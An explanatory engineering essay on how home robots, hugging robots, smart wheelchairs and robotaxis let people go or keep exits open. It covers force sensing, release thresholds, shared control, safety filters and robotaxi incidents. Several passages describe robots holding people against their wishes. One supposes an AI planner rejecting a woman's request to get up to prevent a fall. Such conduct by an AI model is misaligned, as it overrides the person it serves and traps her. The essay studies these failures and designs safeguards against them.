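### Sensing a push through the joints

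A robot can estimate how hard someone is pushing on it even without touch-sensitive skin. The usual method, called a momentum observer, compares how the arm is moving with how it would move if nobody were touching it.

For a single joint, let p be the angular momentum, which is the arm's inertia multiplied by its speed of rotation. The motor's torque τ_m changes p, while friction τ_f and gravity τ_g work against the motor. The observer adds up what these known torques should have done to p since the arm was last at rest, and treats any discrepancy as a torque from outside. Its estimate r is

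r = K × [p − ∫ (τ_m − τ_f − τ_g + r) dt]

where K is a gain that the designer chooses. Differentiating both sides gives dr/dt = K × (τ_ext − r), where τ_ext is the true outside torque. The estimate therefore moves toward the true value, and faster if K is larger. The calculation needs the joint's speed but not its acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly.

*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) uses the multi-joint version of this equation, with a gain of 1/(50 ms). If the woman pushed on the home robot's forearm with 20 N, 0.3 m from the elbow, the true torque at the elbow would be 6 Nm. With the same gain, the estimate would reach 3.8 Nm after 50 ms and 5.7 Nm after 150 ms, so the robot could respond well before she noticed any delay.

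The force estimate depends on how accurately the robot models itself. If the robot picks up a 2 kg pan and doesn't account for it, the extra 20 N looks like someone pulling its hand down. Friction is a bigger problem, especially when the arm is still. A gearbox with 10 Nm of friction can absorb a 20 N push half a meter from the joint without any effect on the motor, so the robot may fail to detect someone pushing against an arm that has stopped on top of her. Torque sensors between the gearbox and the arm avoid this, at extra cost.

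A clamp produces a different pattern of torques from a bump. When someone pushes on the forearm, both the shoulder and the elbow usually register it. If her finger is caught in the crook of the elbow, the forearm and upper arm press on it from opposite sides. These forces cancel out at the shoulder, so only the elbow registers a torque. The robot should then straighten its elbow, because pulling the whole arm back would take her finger with it. (A push aimed straight at the shoulder's axis produces the same pattern, so the test isn't perfect.)

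### Whether to stop, go limp or back away

Mohammad and colleagues compared several reactions on a flat parallel robot, in which three jointed legs move a small platform. The robot reacted in one of four ways once the estimated force passed 10 N, or 40 N in the case of going limp:

- It went limp, meaning that the motors stopped driving it.
- It backed away 50 mm in the direction of the estimated force.
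- It turned the platform by 5 degrees to open the joint that had closed on the object.
- It backed away and opened the joint at the same time.

In a collision with a fixed obstacle at 0.25 m/s, going limp began later because its threshold was higher, but it then ended the contact in 34 ms, compared with 74 ms for backing away. In a clamp, going limp did not end the contact. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that magnetic cogging in the motors kept the joint from opening. Backing away freed the object fastest, and all three active reactions ended the contact in less than 110 ms.

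This is good evidence that a limp robot can keep hold of something, especially since the motors in the experiment had no gear friction. A home robot with gearboxes would probably grip harder when limp.

In the experiments, the robot planned a smooth retreat path starting from its target position, which was inside the obstacle, so it kept pressing briefly after the retreat was triggered. Softening the controller's spring shortened the contact. In collisions at about 0.4 m/s, contact ended at 55 ms with the softest setting and at about 100 ms with the stiffest, and the force peaked at 70 N. A robot that starts its retreat from its actual position can leave sooner, but it will move less smoothly.

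The group also trained a neural network to distinguish clamps from collisions using the estimated forces. In postures not included in its training data, the network correctly classified 80% of clamps and 85% of collisions. If the robot misclassifies a contact and the force rises past 40 N, it abandons its first reaction and goes limp. This is a reasonable way to limit force, but going limp was the one reaction that failed to open a clamp, so it may not free a person whose clamp was misclassified.

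A home robot could back off slightly from any unexpected contact, then use the contact's duration to distinguish a bump from a trapped person. A bump ends within a fraction of a second, so if the contact has lasted half a second, the robot should assume that someone cannot get away.

These were bench tests with objects. In an earlier paper from the group, *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023), the clamped object was a traffic cone. Backing away from a person raises further problems. If the home robot has an arm on each side of the woman, moving one away from her could press the other into her. If its hand is closed around her wrist, backing away pulls her out of her chair, so the hand has to open before the arm moves.

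### What hugging robots have taught researchers about letting go

The clearest experiments on releasing people come from HuggieBot, a series of hugging robots developed mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. A hug is a hold that someone has asked for, and the robot has to let go when they stop wanting it.

For *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2018), Block and Kuchenbecker padded and heated a PR2 research robot and put a touch sensor on its back. Thirty people, mostly young and with technical backgrounds, each tried twelve hugs, nine of which combined three levels of pressure with three durations. They preferred hugs in which the robot squeezed them and let go as soon as they were ready.

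*The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) reports that users ended a hug by pressing a sensor. They had to put a hand in one particular place, which did not come naturally to everyone. *In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2021) instead describes the same sensor as detecting when the user stopped touching the robot. The difference matters for someone who is trapped because, unlike letting go, pressing a sensor requires a free hand and some presence of mind. The second paper also reports that users of the first robot disliked being let go too soon as well as too late.

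HuggieBot 2.0 had two padded Kinova arms and an inflated torso with a pressure sensor in the back. If the user took their hands off the robot's back, the pressure in the torso fell and the arms opened. The arms also opened if the user leaned back hard enough to produce more than 20 Nm of torque at one of the robot's shoulder or elbow joints.

Thirty-two people aged 21 to 60 each exchanged eight hugs with the robot. These covered every combination of three features, each on or off:

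- Starting the hug when the camera saw the person approach, instead of when they pressed a key.
- Adjusting the arms to the person's size.
- Haptic release, meaning release in response to touch. With this off, the robot opened its arms one second after they had fully closed.

After each hug, participants rated the robot from 0 to 10 for safety, naturalness, enjoyment, intelligence and friendliness. None of the features significantly changed the safety rating, which was high throughout. Adjusting to the person's size significantly improved the other four ratings. Haptic release produced only small, statistically insignificant improvements.

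The comments were more favorable to haptic release. Seventeen participants (53%) said they preferred it, with complaints that the timed hug was "too short!" or that "he didn't want to hug me!" One of the paper's six "commandments" is that a hugging robot should reliably release people who want to leave. The ratings in this study do little to support that commandment, and the comments are mostly about robots that let go early.

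The timed hugs lasted only a second once the arms had closed, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when a robot holds on too long. The high safety ratings don't settle that question either, because the participants had volunteered to hug a robot and the experimenter had told them about the emergency stop and how to end a hug. A confused person at home might rate the same robot very differently.

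*Embodied, visible, and courteous* describes an experiment in which participants held a robotic hand while talking to a virtual pop idol, who then announced the end of the conversation. In the "courteous" condition, the hand kept holding on even if the participant tried to let go, and some people pulled free by force. The label "courteous" suggests how easily a designer could program an unwanted hold as a friendly gesture.

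#### How hard 20 Nm is

A push 0.4 m from the joint must be 50 N to reach 20 Nm. The woman could just manage this from her armchair in the morning, but not in the evening, when she can push with only 40 N. If she pushed 0.2 m from the joint, she would need 100 N.

The person would also have to push harder than the robot had squeezed. HuggieBot 2.0's shoulder joints stopped closing at a torque of 10 Nm, equivalent to 25 N applied 0.4 m from the joint. Triggering a release at that distance took twice the force, or 50 N.

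Pushing below the threshold had little effect. Block and colleagues say the joints were hard to move from outside while the power was on, so release depended on the sensors and software. The paper on the next version says users could overpower the arms if necessary, but neither paper gives the force required.

The next version, HuggieBot 3.0, could also rub, pat and squeeze people during a hug. People might push against the arms by accident during these gestures, so the team first raised the release threshold to 60 Nm, or 150 N at 0.4 m. Some pilot users found it too hard to get away, so the team lowered the threshold to 40 Nm (100 N) during gestures and kept it at 20 Nm the rest of the time. A threshold that prevents accidental releases by healthy adults could therefore trap weaker adults.

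Block and colleagues also report that when HuggieBot 3.0 performed a squeeze of fixed length, its software could not process a request for release until the squeeze was over. These squeezes last about two seconds, so the delay probably troubled nobody in the study, but the same programming pattern around a longer action could keep someone trapped for minutes. After starting a pat or a rub, by contrast, the robot ignored new gestures for 2.5 seconds but kept checking whether the user wanted to leave.

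The hugging robot averaged three torque readings before it stopped closing its arms, so that one false reading from sensor noise wouldn't leave the hug loose. It needed only one reading to release the person, because an unnecessary release was a smaller problem than a delayed one.

#### When the robot waits for a signal that never comes

A hugging robot at the Honda Research Institute shows what can happen when designers have not planned for a missing signal. *Learning Whole-Body Human-Robot Haptic Interaction in Social Contexts* (Campbell and Yamane, 2020) describes a robot with two padded arms and a torso, fitted with 61 force sensors. It was trained on 121 hugs in which a person controlled it remotely. The robot learned to use the posture and touch of the person it was hugging to estimate how far the hug had progressed, and to move accordingly.

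Three people then tested it with 66 hugs, of which 54 succeeded. Thirty of the hugs were deliberately unusual, and the 12 failures presumably came from these, since the robot responded reasonably to every ordinary hug. In one unusual hug, the person put their arms around the robot without touching it. The robot reached the step where it should have detected pressure, detected none, and waited "indefinitely until cancelled." Block, Seifi and colleagues say the person was trapped until an experimenter stepped in.

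The robot's sensors and motors were working, and during an ordinary long hug it was right to wait until the other person withdrew. But it also kept holding when information was missing. By contrast, once a hug had begun, HuggieBot 2.0 opened its arms when it stopped sensing pressure on its back.

### Signals and how they fail

The home robot can't rely on one signal. According to the official guidance on deprivation of liberty, people can object without words, so a robot needs to notice some of the same things a carer would. The table lists likely signals, based on reasoning about the home robot and not on measured error rates.

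| Signal | Why the robot might miss it | What it might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | She is too weak to reach the threshold, or friction hides the push | She leans forward to stand up |
| Pulling away | She pulls along a straight arm, which puts almost no torque on its joints | She steadies herself |
| Going rigid | She hardly moves, so the forces barely change | She tenses with the effort of standing |
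| Letting go of the robot | She clutches it because she is afraid | She lets go to scratch her nose |
| Saying "stop" or "let go" | The television is loud, or she can't find the word | She is talking to the cat |
| Crying out | She only gasps | Her hip hurts, but she still wants help |
| Pressing a button | It is out of reach, or she forgets it exists | She leans on it |

Small touches can be hard to detect. In *Blower-Powered Soft Inflatable Joints for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, researchers tracked the air pressure inside an inflatable hugging robot. Strong hugs, light hugs and handshakes visibly changed the pressure, but a tap was difficult to detect from the size of the change alone. Someone who tapped the robot's back to be let go might therefore get no response.

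A designer could train a model to recognize all these signals, but the model would probably work worst for people who behave unusually. HuggieBot 3.0's gesture recognizer was right about 86% of the time on average, but only 54% for one participant. Another participant, when asked to squeeze the robot, let go and pressed again, which produces a pressure reading like that of someone leaving. These users were between 22 and 38, and a confused woman of 80 may differ from them more than they differed from each other.

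Combining signals helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. A robot that missed 20% of pushes and 20% of spoken requests would miss both only 4% of the time if the misses were independent. But a person who freezes in fear neither pushes nor speaks, so every hold also needs a time limit.

Another option is to have the robot keep holding the person only while it receives a signal to continue. The woman could grip a handle on the robot's forearm while it helps her up, and the robot would stop helping when she let go. It should also stop if the handle's sensor fails. But frightened people hold on tight, so the robot still has to respond when she pushes or speaks while gripping the handle.

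### What a mistake costs

A robot that misses a signal restrains someone, while one that responds to a false signal withdraws help she wanted. If p is the probability that she wants to be released, the robot should act when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of acting when she didn't want it to, and C_miss is the cost of failing to act when she did.

Suppose the woman is safely seated and the robot is holding her forearm. Letting go by mistake might have a cost of 1, because she can simply take its hand again, and holding on against her wishes a cost of 20. The robot should then let go if there is even a 5% chance that she wants it to. (These costs are invented, and a different team would choose others.)

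Opening the hands is far more dangerous during a lift. If the person's hips are 20 cm above the seat and her legs give way, she lands with about 118 joules of energy, nearly 16 times that of the home robot's bump at half a meter per second. Missing the chair would be worse. If the harm of dropping her is scored at 200, the robot should open its hands only when the probability that she wants to be released is at least 91%.

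When the robot is unsure, it can lower her back into the chair so that she isn't stuck. If this is a mistake, she has lost only a few seconds and some effort. Giving that mistake a weight of 2 lowers the threshold to about 9%. The robot doesn't need a much better detector if it has a response that does little harm when the detector is wrong.

If the robot lowers a person every time she leans forward, it will never help her stand, because people lean forward to get up. Using its forearms as handrails at her sides would avoid much of the confusion between trying to stand and wanting to be released, because she would have nothing in front of her to push against.

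### A release procedure for the home robot

The following procedure puts these ideas in order. The numbers are illustrative, and the team would adjust them after testing.

1. The robot starts a release if it detects any one signal, without waiting for a second. A sideways or forward push counts if it reaches 10 N for 0.2 seconds or moves an arm by 3 cm. The robot also starts a release if a hold has lasted 20 seconds or a sensor it needs has stopped reporting.
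2. Within 0.1 seconds, the arms stop moving toward her. The controller takes their current position as the new target and softens its spring, so that they don't keep pressing.
3. The robot checks whether it is supporting her. If it is carrying more than 20 N of her weight, or can't tell, it lowers her onto the seat at 5 cm per second. From 20 cm up, this takes four seconds. If she is already standing, it opens its hands and keeps its forearms still, like a handrail, until she takes her weight off them.
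4. The hands open completely before the arms move. Then the arms swing out to the sides.
5. The base rolls back a meter, away from the direction she is facing or trying to go.
6. If the robot still detects contact three seconds after the hands should have opened, it cuts power to the joints that swing freely without it, sounds an alarm and calls her daughter.
7. The robot does not take hold of her again until she reaches for it or asks for help. It records what triggered the release and how long it took.

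No other task may delay these steps, including speaking, planning or finishing a movement.

The third step will sometimes frustrate her if she wants the robot to let go at once. Four seconds will feel long, and she may struggle. The robot can say what it is doing ("I'm putting you down, then I'll let go"), but she may not hear or believe it. A carer halfway through lifting someone faces the same problem.

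### Testing whether it works

A tester can start with a padded dummy forearm that contains a force sensor. The robot catches the forearm in each place where a person could get trapped, such as in the hand, in the crook of the elbow and between an arm and the armchair. For each place, the tester triggers every kind of release in each of the robot's normal states, including squeezing, talking and restarting its software. Four places, eight triggers and five states make 160 combinations. If no weight is involved, the force should fall to zero within about two seconds and never exceed 30 N. Testing releases only while HuggieBot 3.0 was holding still would have missed the problem with timed squeezes.

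Two cases should have separate tests. In one, the dummy gives no signal, and the robot has to let go when the time limit is reached. In the other, the robot closes its arms around someone without touching them, as in the Honda study.

To test transfers, the tester can trigger a release at several heights with a 60 kg dummy. The robot should never drop the dummy, which should reach the seat at no more than the planned 5 cm per second. The tester should also cut the power and crash the controller at each height, because the release procedure depends on both the power and the controller.

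Tests should include volunteers about as old and as weak as the woman, with a helper beside them, a mat on the floor and a separate way to stop the test. The researchers would ask them to get away at a random moment without telling them which signals the robot recognizes. In the HuggieBot studies, participants learned beforehand how to end a hug, so the results don't show what people do when nobody has explained it. Before selling the robot, the team needs to know whether most volunteers first try something it doesn't recognize, such as twisting their wrists free when it recognizes only pushes and words.

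The team also has to count unnecessary releases during ordinary use. If the robot lowers the woman by mistake in one transfer out of five, her daughter may well ask someone to make it less sensitive. At the setting that annoys the family least, the woman might be unable to trigger a release in the evening. The team could prevent this by letting the household raise the sensitivity but not lower it below the level at which she passed the test.

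## Leaving the person in charge of direction and exits

When a robot is turning a woman's walker toward the bathroom, having it release her promptly doesn't help, because she is the one holding on. She needs the walker's support and also wants to choose where it goes, so the controller has to combine her command with the robot's. Engineers call this shared control and have studied it mostly on powered wheelchairs. Even a robot that is only standing nearby can affect where she goes by narrowing the way to the door, and a self-driving car can keep her from getting out.

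### What blending does to a turn

Many shared-control systems take a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − α) × u_person + α × u_robot

Here u_person is the person's command from a joystick or handles, u_robot is the command the robot's program computes, and α is the robot's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the woman turns her walker 30° toward the garden door while the robot's command is straight ahead. With α = 0.7, the walker turns 0.3 × 30° + 0.7 × 0° = 9°. After three meters it has moved about half a meter sideways instead of a meter and a half, and she misses the door.

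Turning harder may not help. Count a full left turn as +1 and a full right turn as −1. If she commands full left and the robot commands full right, the result is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α. At α = 0.7 this is −0.4, so the walker turns right while she is steering left as hard as she can. If α is below 0.5, she can always override the robot with full effort. For half her effort to be enough, as with the force limit, α must be below one third.

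In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested how blending affects people's sense of control. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a small can, without knowing the value of α. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but the participants felt less in control. Most could detect a difference of 0.2 in α but not 0.1, so a system that raised α in small steps might take over without anyone noticing.

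In another part of the experiment, participants could set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. In two-thirds of the trials they didn't adjust it during the task, and in just over half the average setting stayed at or near 0.5. The manufacturer's default may therefore determine how much control most people have. Collier and colleagues also note that many systems raise α as they become more certain of the person's goal. If the home robot is 90% sure that the woman is going to the bathroom, such a rule gives her less influence than if the robot were unsure, even when she is going somewhere else.

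They suggest monitoring the angle between what the user commands and what the robot does, which is 21° in the walker example. The home robot could set α to zero whenever this angle stays above 15° for two seconds (illustrative numbers), because steady disagreement probably means the robot has the wrong destination.

Constant correction can bother people even when the destination is right. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026), 18 adults in their twenties and thirties pushed a powered wheelchair from one doorway to another. The chair either gave no help, steered continuously toward the participant's own average path, or steered mainly near the doorways. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of agency at 5.69 without help, 4.81 with continuous help and 5.48 with help near the doorways.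 Some said the chair moved as if it were on rails when it steered continuously. Their accuracy at the far doorway was about the same in all three conditions.

That chair added the robot's turn to the person's instead of averaging them. Adding keeps the person's command at full strength, but the robot's part still needs a cap. The chair turned fastest when the forces on its two handles differed by 40 N. If the woman can manage a difference of only 10 N on a tired evening, she can turn the chair at a quarter of its top rate. For her to overrule the robot with half that effort, its correction would have to stay below an eighth of the top rate.

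A walker can also steer someone by misinterpreting the force from her hands. With the same formula, a person who pushes with a force of 20 N with one hand and none with the other turns at half the maximum rate, even if she means to go straight. *Vision-Based Fuzzy Control System for Smart Walkers* (2025) addresses this problem for stroke survivors who can use only one arm. In a test with five participants, its controller kept the walker's direction steadier and reduced the strain on their wrists.

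### Braking, yielding and advising

There are other ways to help besides blending. The table compares four schemes for when the woman steers toward something the robot's program treats as a hazard.

| Scheme | What the walker or chair does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | Turns partly away | She ends up somewhere she didn't choose |
| Braking only | Slows, then stops | She is stuck in front of the obstacle |
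| Resistance she can overcome | Pulls gently toward another path and yields if she keeps pushing | The pull is too strong for her on a weak day |
| Advice alone | Says what is ahead and suggests a way around | She doesn't hear it, or doesn't understand it in time |

A wheelchair that brakes and stays stopped confines anyone who can't get out of it, even though braking seems the most modest of the physical schemes because the machine never picks a direction. Small safety margins can have the same effect. A wheelchair 65 cm wide that had to keep 30 cm of clearance on each side would need a gap of 1.25 m, so it would not go through an ordinary doorway.

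*Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) describes a wheelchair that follows a path the user selects on a map. If the chair leaves the path, it is drawn back as if on elastic, but the user can overcome the pull and steer away. Five people with cerebral palsy or brain injuries who previously could not drive a powered wheelchair independently all managed to drive this one.

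An elastic pull needs a limit because it grows with distance. At 40 N per meter, a walker one meter off the path would pull as hard as the woman can when she is tired in the evening. A team could cap the pull at 15 N and let it fade to zero after she has steadily resisted it for five seconds. Car drivers can already override steering assistance by force in much the same way.

*Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a wheelchair that combined braking with spoken advice. When its camera detected an obstacle ahead, the chair blocked movement toward it but left the other directions open. If the chair stayed stopped for about two seconds, a voice suggested a way around, such as "try turning left," and repeated the suggestion every five seconds.

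Five residents of a care institution enrolled, and two, aged 69 and 62, completed the trial. With the system, both had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding. Neither finished the obstacle course faster, and one was slower. One followed 76.5% of the correct prompts and the other followed 56.4%. Two people are too few to estimate how well advice works in general, but these figures are a poor basis for relying on voice prompts alone near a staircase.

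### What people said about being stopped or corrected

Viswanathan and colleagues asked ten people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, aged 62 to 98, to compare different kinds of help. All lived in long-term care homes in British Columbia. The chair seemed to act on its own, but a researcher standing nearby was correcting it with a wireless joystick. Each participant tried five tasks, including entering an elevator and parking under a table, in three modes:

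- Basic safety: the chair slowed down within 0.6 m of an obstacle and stopped within 0.3 m.
- Steering correction: the chair turned away from obstacles within 0.3 m, usually without slowing down.
- Automatic: the chair did all the driving, and the user could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling a researcher.

The participants ranked the modes after each task, which gave 50 comparisons for each pair. They preferred steering correction to basic safety in 28 comparisons and the reverse in 9. They preferred steering correction to the automatic mode in 26 and the reverse in 17. The other comparisons showed no clear preference.

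Most complaints about basic safety were about being left stuck. One man said that it "stopped a lot" and left him to find the way around by trial and error. A woman complained that "it takes hours to get in here." But steering correction also annoyed people when it conflicted with what they were doing, and it made the chair jerk when they and the hidden operator disagreed.

These results support helping people around obstacles, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing where people go. The researchers gave each participant a destination, so the chair was always correcting toward a place the person had agreed to reach. Participants' comments suggest that they wanted control over where they went. One wanted the chair to go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing," as long as nobody got hurt. Another objected to spoken directions because he sometimes liked to go his own way, and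 a third said that the automatic mode would have to let him change his mind about the destination.

Some people want the machine to drive. One participant said she would use the automatic mode all day because she was lazy. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted it when his symptoms made movement difficult and preferred to drive himself at other times. People who choose to be driven are still in charge, provided that they can change their minds partway through a trip.

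Refusing all assistance would also limit people's freedom. Five of the ten people had already been denied a powered wheelchair. In *Wheelchair as a nexus*, an older stroke patient in China says he worries about losing control of an electric wheelchair, but with a manual one he has to ask a caregiver for help every time.

Studies with other groups suggest that one setting won't suit everyone. A trial summarized by How and colleagues tested a chair called CARMEN with 18 mostly older adults with disabilities. All finished a household course when they shared control with the chair, but some couldn't when it only prevented collisions. Users with high cognitive ability may have resisted the help, though. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of assistance varied substantially with the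 person's impairment, the control device, the task and the length of use.

Designers also need to be careful about what they count as success. Robohub's *Shared control for wheelchairs* describes a chair that weighted the user's and the robot's commands by how efficient each was. All 30 rehabilitation patients completed the task, but an efficiency score would also reduce the influence of someone who takes a longer route to look out of a window. *CoNav Chair* (2025) reports that users supplied almost four times less of the control with shared control than with manual driving, and treats this as a lighter burden, though it could equally mean that they had less say.

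*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) tested several assistance schemes in a simulator. One had about as many collisions as unaided driving but a much lower safety rating, and participants called its help "too aggressive." Participants liked the paper's own method more, but it sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of runs went unfinished. At that rate, someone who makes ten trips a day would fail to finish about two trips a week.

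There is little evidence on people like the woman. *Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults* found only four such chairs that had been tested with this group, all from its own authors and their collaborators. For the home robot, a reasonable starting point would be to keep α at or below 0.3, steer around obstacles only on the way to where she is already heading, and help mainly at doorways. The team would then test these settings with her.

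### Filters that keep a way out open

When the robot isn't touching her or her walker, she gives it no command to blend with its own, so the controller needs a rule that keeps the robot from blocking her way out. A safety filter can enforce this rule. It sits between the motors and the program that proposes movements, and it changes each command only as much as needed to keep a stated condition true.

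*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, explains a widely used kind of filter based on a control barrier function. Its steps are as follows:

1. The designer expresses the condition as a number h, which is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit.
2. The robot's program proposes a velocity.
3. The filter calculates how fast h would change at that velocity, written dh/dt.
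4. If dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant, the velocity goes to the motors unchanged.
5. If not, the filter finds the nearest velocity that satisfies the inequality and sends that instead.

The inequality lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, which is always above zero.

For the home robot, let h be the width of the best free path from the woman to the door, minus the 0.9 m she needs with her walker. With γ = 1 per second, a path 1.3 m wide has h = 0.4 m and may narrow by at most 0.4 m/s. At 1.0 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s. If the robot is moving along the 1.3 m path at 0.3 m/s and into it at 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts the sideways speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along the path unchanged. It keeps reducing the sideways speed as the path narrows.

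The same rule makes the robot widen a path that is already too narrow. At 0.6 m, h is −0.3, so the robot must widen the path by at least 0.3 m/s. But the rule lets the widening slow as the path approaches the 0.9 m limit, so the path may never quite reach it. If the team sets the limit at 1.0 m instead, the path reaches the required 0.9 m in about 1.4 seconds.

The choice of γ matters too. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with one parameter that sets how aggressively it intervenes. In the exit example, γ = 5 would let a 1.3 m path narrow at up to 2 m/s, so the filter would hardly act until the robot was almost in the way. With γ = 0.2, the path could narrow at only 0.08 m/s, and the robot would move very slowly around the living room.

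If a system also blends commands, the filter should come after the blend, because two safe commands can average to an unsafe one. If the woman steers to the left of a post and the robot to the right, the averaged command may lead straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this order in a system where a person and an automatic program jointly control a robot.

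The team already permits the robot to block a doorway briefly while passing through, so the filter needs an exception for this. The exception should apply only when the woman isn't heading for the door.

#### Where the exit filter fails

The guarantee covers only what h measures. If the cameras miss the grandchild behind the sofa, the robot can block the child's path while leaving the woman's open. The robot could keep a path open from every part of the room where a person could be, but in a small, crowded room that may leave it nowhere to stand.

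Several robots can together exceed the limit on how fast a person's path may narrow, even if each one stays within it. If the home robot and a delivery robot each narrow the 1.3 m path at 0.4 m/s, it shrinks at 0.8 m/s. Halving each robot's allowance fixes this, but only if each detects the other.

The filter may fail to protect a person who is standing still. If the robot stops beside her and leaves a path exactly 0.9 m wide, the filter will register an open exit for as long as she stays there, even if she is standing still because she doesn't dare walk past the robot. The team could require more space near her body and have the robot back away if she looks toward the door without moving. If another person is standing in the only gap, the robot may be unable to widen it by moving, so the filter needs a fallback, such as having the robot move to the wall and wait.

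The value of h can also jump. Suppose h follows the route past the sofa, which is 1.3 m wide, and somebody pushes an armchair across it. The best remaining route, around the table, is 0.7 m wide, so h drops from 0.4 to −0.2 at once. A limit on how fast h may change can't prevent that. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) states that the mathematical guarantee requires h to change smoothly. Even if h always follows the widest route, its rate of change can shift abruptly when another route becomes the widest. The team can reduce the problem by giving each route its own h, protecting the one the woman is using, and allowing a switch only to a route that is already wide enough. If something other than the robot closes the route, the robot still has to react afterward.

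### When a car won't let its passenger out

The exit problem is plainest in a self-driving car, because the passenger starts out inside the robot. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction." One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually opened the door and left.

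Other passengers were afraid to get out because their taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Gizmodo's *Getting Stuck Inside a Glitching Robotaxi Is a Whole New Thing* reproduces a post by Zeyi Yang, who wrote that some people were trapped for more than an hour and that one took 30 minutes to reach a customer representative. Police reported no injuries. The doors may well have been unlocked throughout, but these passengers couldn't safely step onto the road.

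According to Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* (2026), a Waymo passenger in San Francisco had arrived and could have stepped out onto the sidewalk, but the inside handle didn't open the door. She called support, and an employee asked whether she had pulled the handle twice. She had, and he unlocked the car remotely. The account rests on her own video, and she said she never received an official explanation, so the cause is unknown.

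Companies and passengers sometimes disagree about whether anyone was trapped. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* quotes Waymo's reply that the riders had pressed "pull over" and could have left safely at any time. If Waymo is right, the car still failed to make clear to the riders that they could leave.

A moving car confines its passenger whether or not the doors are locked. OECD's *AI-Driven Taxi Malfunctions, Traps Passenger in Los Angeles* (2025), a machine-written database entry, concerns a man whose Waymo kept driving in circles. (IBTimes UK places what seems to be the same incident in Phoenix.)

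An attack from outside calls for a different response. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a passenger named Fulop, whose attacker hammered on the windows. Self-driving cars stop when a person is close, so the attacker could keep the car there by standing next to it. Fulop didn't think it was safe to run, so he needed the car to drive away.

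These cases suggest what a stop-and-let-out function has to do:

- Every passenger can start it with a large physical control or by saying "let me out." It needs no phone, no reason and no approval from staff.
- The car stops at the nearest place where someone can step out safely and announces where that is and how long it will take. At 80 km/h, an exit 2 km ahead is 90 seconds away, which is a long time to wait without being told anything.
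- Once the car has stopped, one pull on an ordinary handle opens the door, through a mechanical link that works without the computer or the main battery.
- If the car can't leave a traffic lane, it alerts the police, tells the passenger which side the traffic is on, and leaves the doors openable.
- The passenger can tell the car to drive on, if there is room to do so without hitting anyone.
- The car doesn't move off until the passenger is clear of it.

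Remote staff can help with all of this, but it should also work without them, because a fault in shared software can stop the whole fleet at once. If 100 cars stop and ten assistants spend five minutes on each, the last passengers wait 45 minutes for an answer.

The function must also work for people the car hasn't noticed. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Transported Undetected Person Trapped in Trunk in Los Angeles* reproduces a 2025 report about a man who climbed into an open trunk and couldn't get out. The next customer found him when the car arrived to pick her up. A button beside the seats wouldn't have helped him, so the trunk needs its own release on the inside, as a refrigerator does.

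Rescuers also need a way into robotaxis. In the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders" (2026), Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief near Phoenix, asks for a single standard procedure for immobilizing the cars, opening their doors and contacting remote staff.

### Keeping the release out of the planner's reach

Every safeguard so far can fail if it has to go through the planner, the AI model that chooses what the robot does. Suppose the planner has kept the woman in her armchair to prevent a fall. If her request to get up goes to the same planner, the error that made it hold her can also make it reject the request. If the planner crashes, she will get no response. Even a working planner may take seconds to respond, but the release procedure requires the arms to stop within 0.1 seconds.

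The team should therefore connect her push, her voice and the release button to a separate, simple controller that can command the motors directly. The order of authority might be:

1. Force limits, which nothing can override.
2. The release controller.
3. The exit filter and other safety filters.
4. Her steering command, with the cap on α.
5. The planner.

The planner may start a release, but it can't prevent, delay or cancel one. It also can't change α, γ or the release thresholds, which the team stores on a computer that the planner can't write to. The same applies to people acting at a distance. The daughter or a car company's staff can open a hand or a door remotely, but they can't use that connection to keep it shut. (Any restriction that someone has properly authorized needs its own path, with the time limit and record described earlier.)

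It matters whether the release takes priority over the filters. If a lamp is standing next to the armchair, a collision filter might stop the robot's arm from swinging out and leave the woman trapped behind it. If the release overrides the filter, the arm swings out and frees her, knocking over the lamp. The force limits still apply, so the robot can't free her by shoving the grandchild.

Ordinary hardware can block a command before it reaches the motors. The wheelchair that How and colleagues tested could do this with a small microcontroller between the joystick and the motor controller. That microcontroller let the computer veto the driver's commands, but a home robot could use a similar part to let the person veto the planner's.

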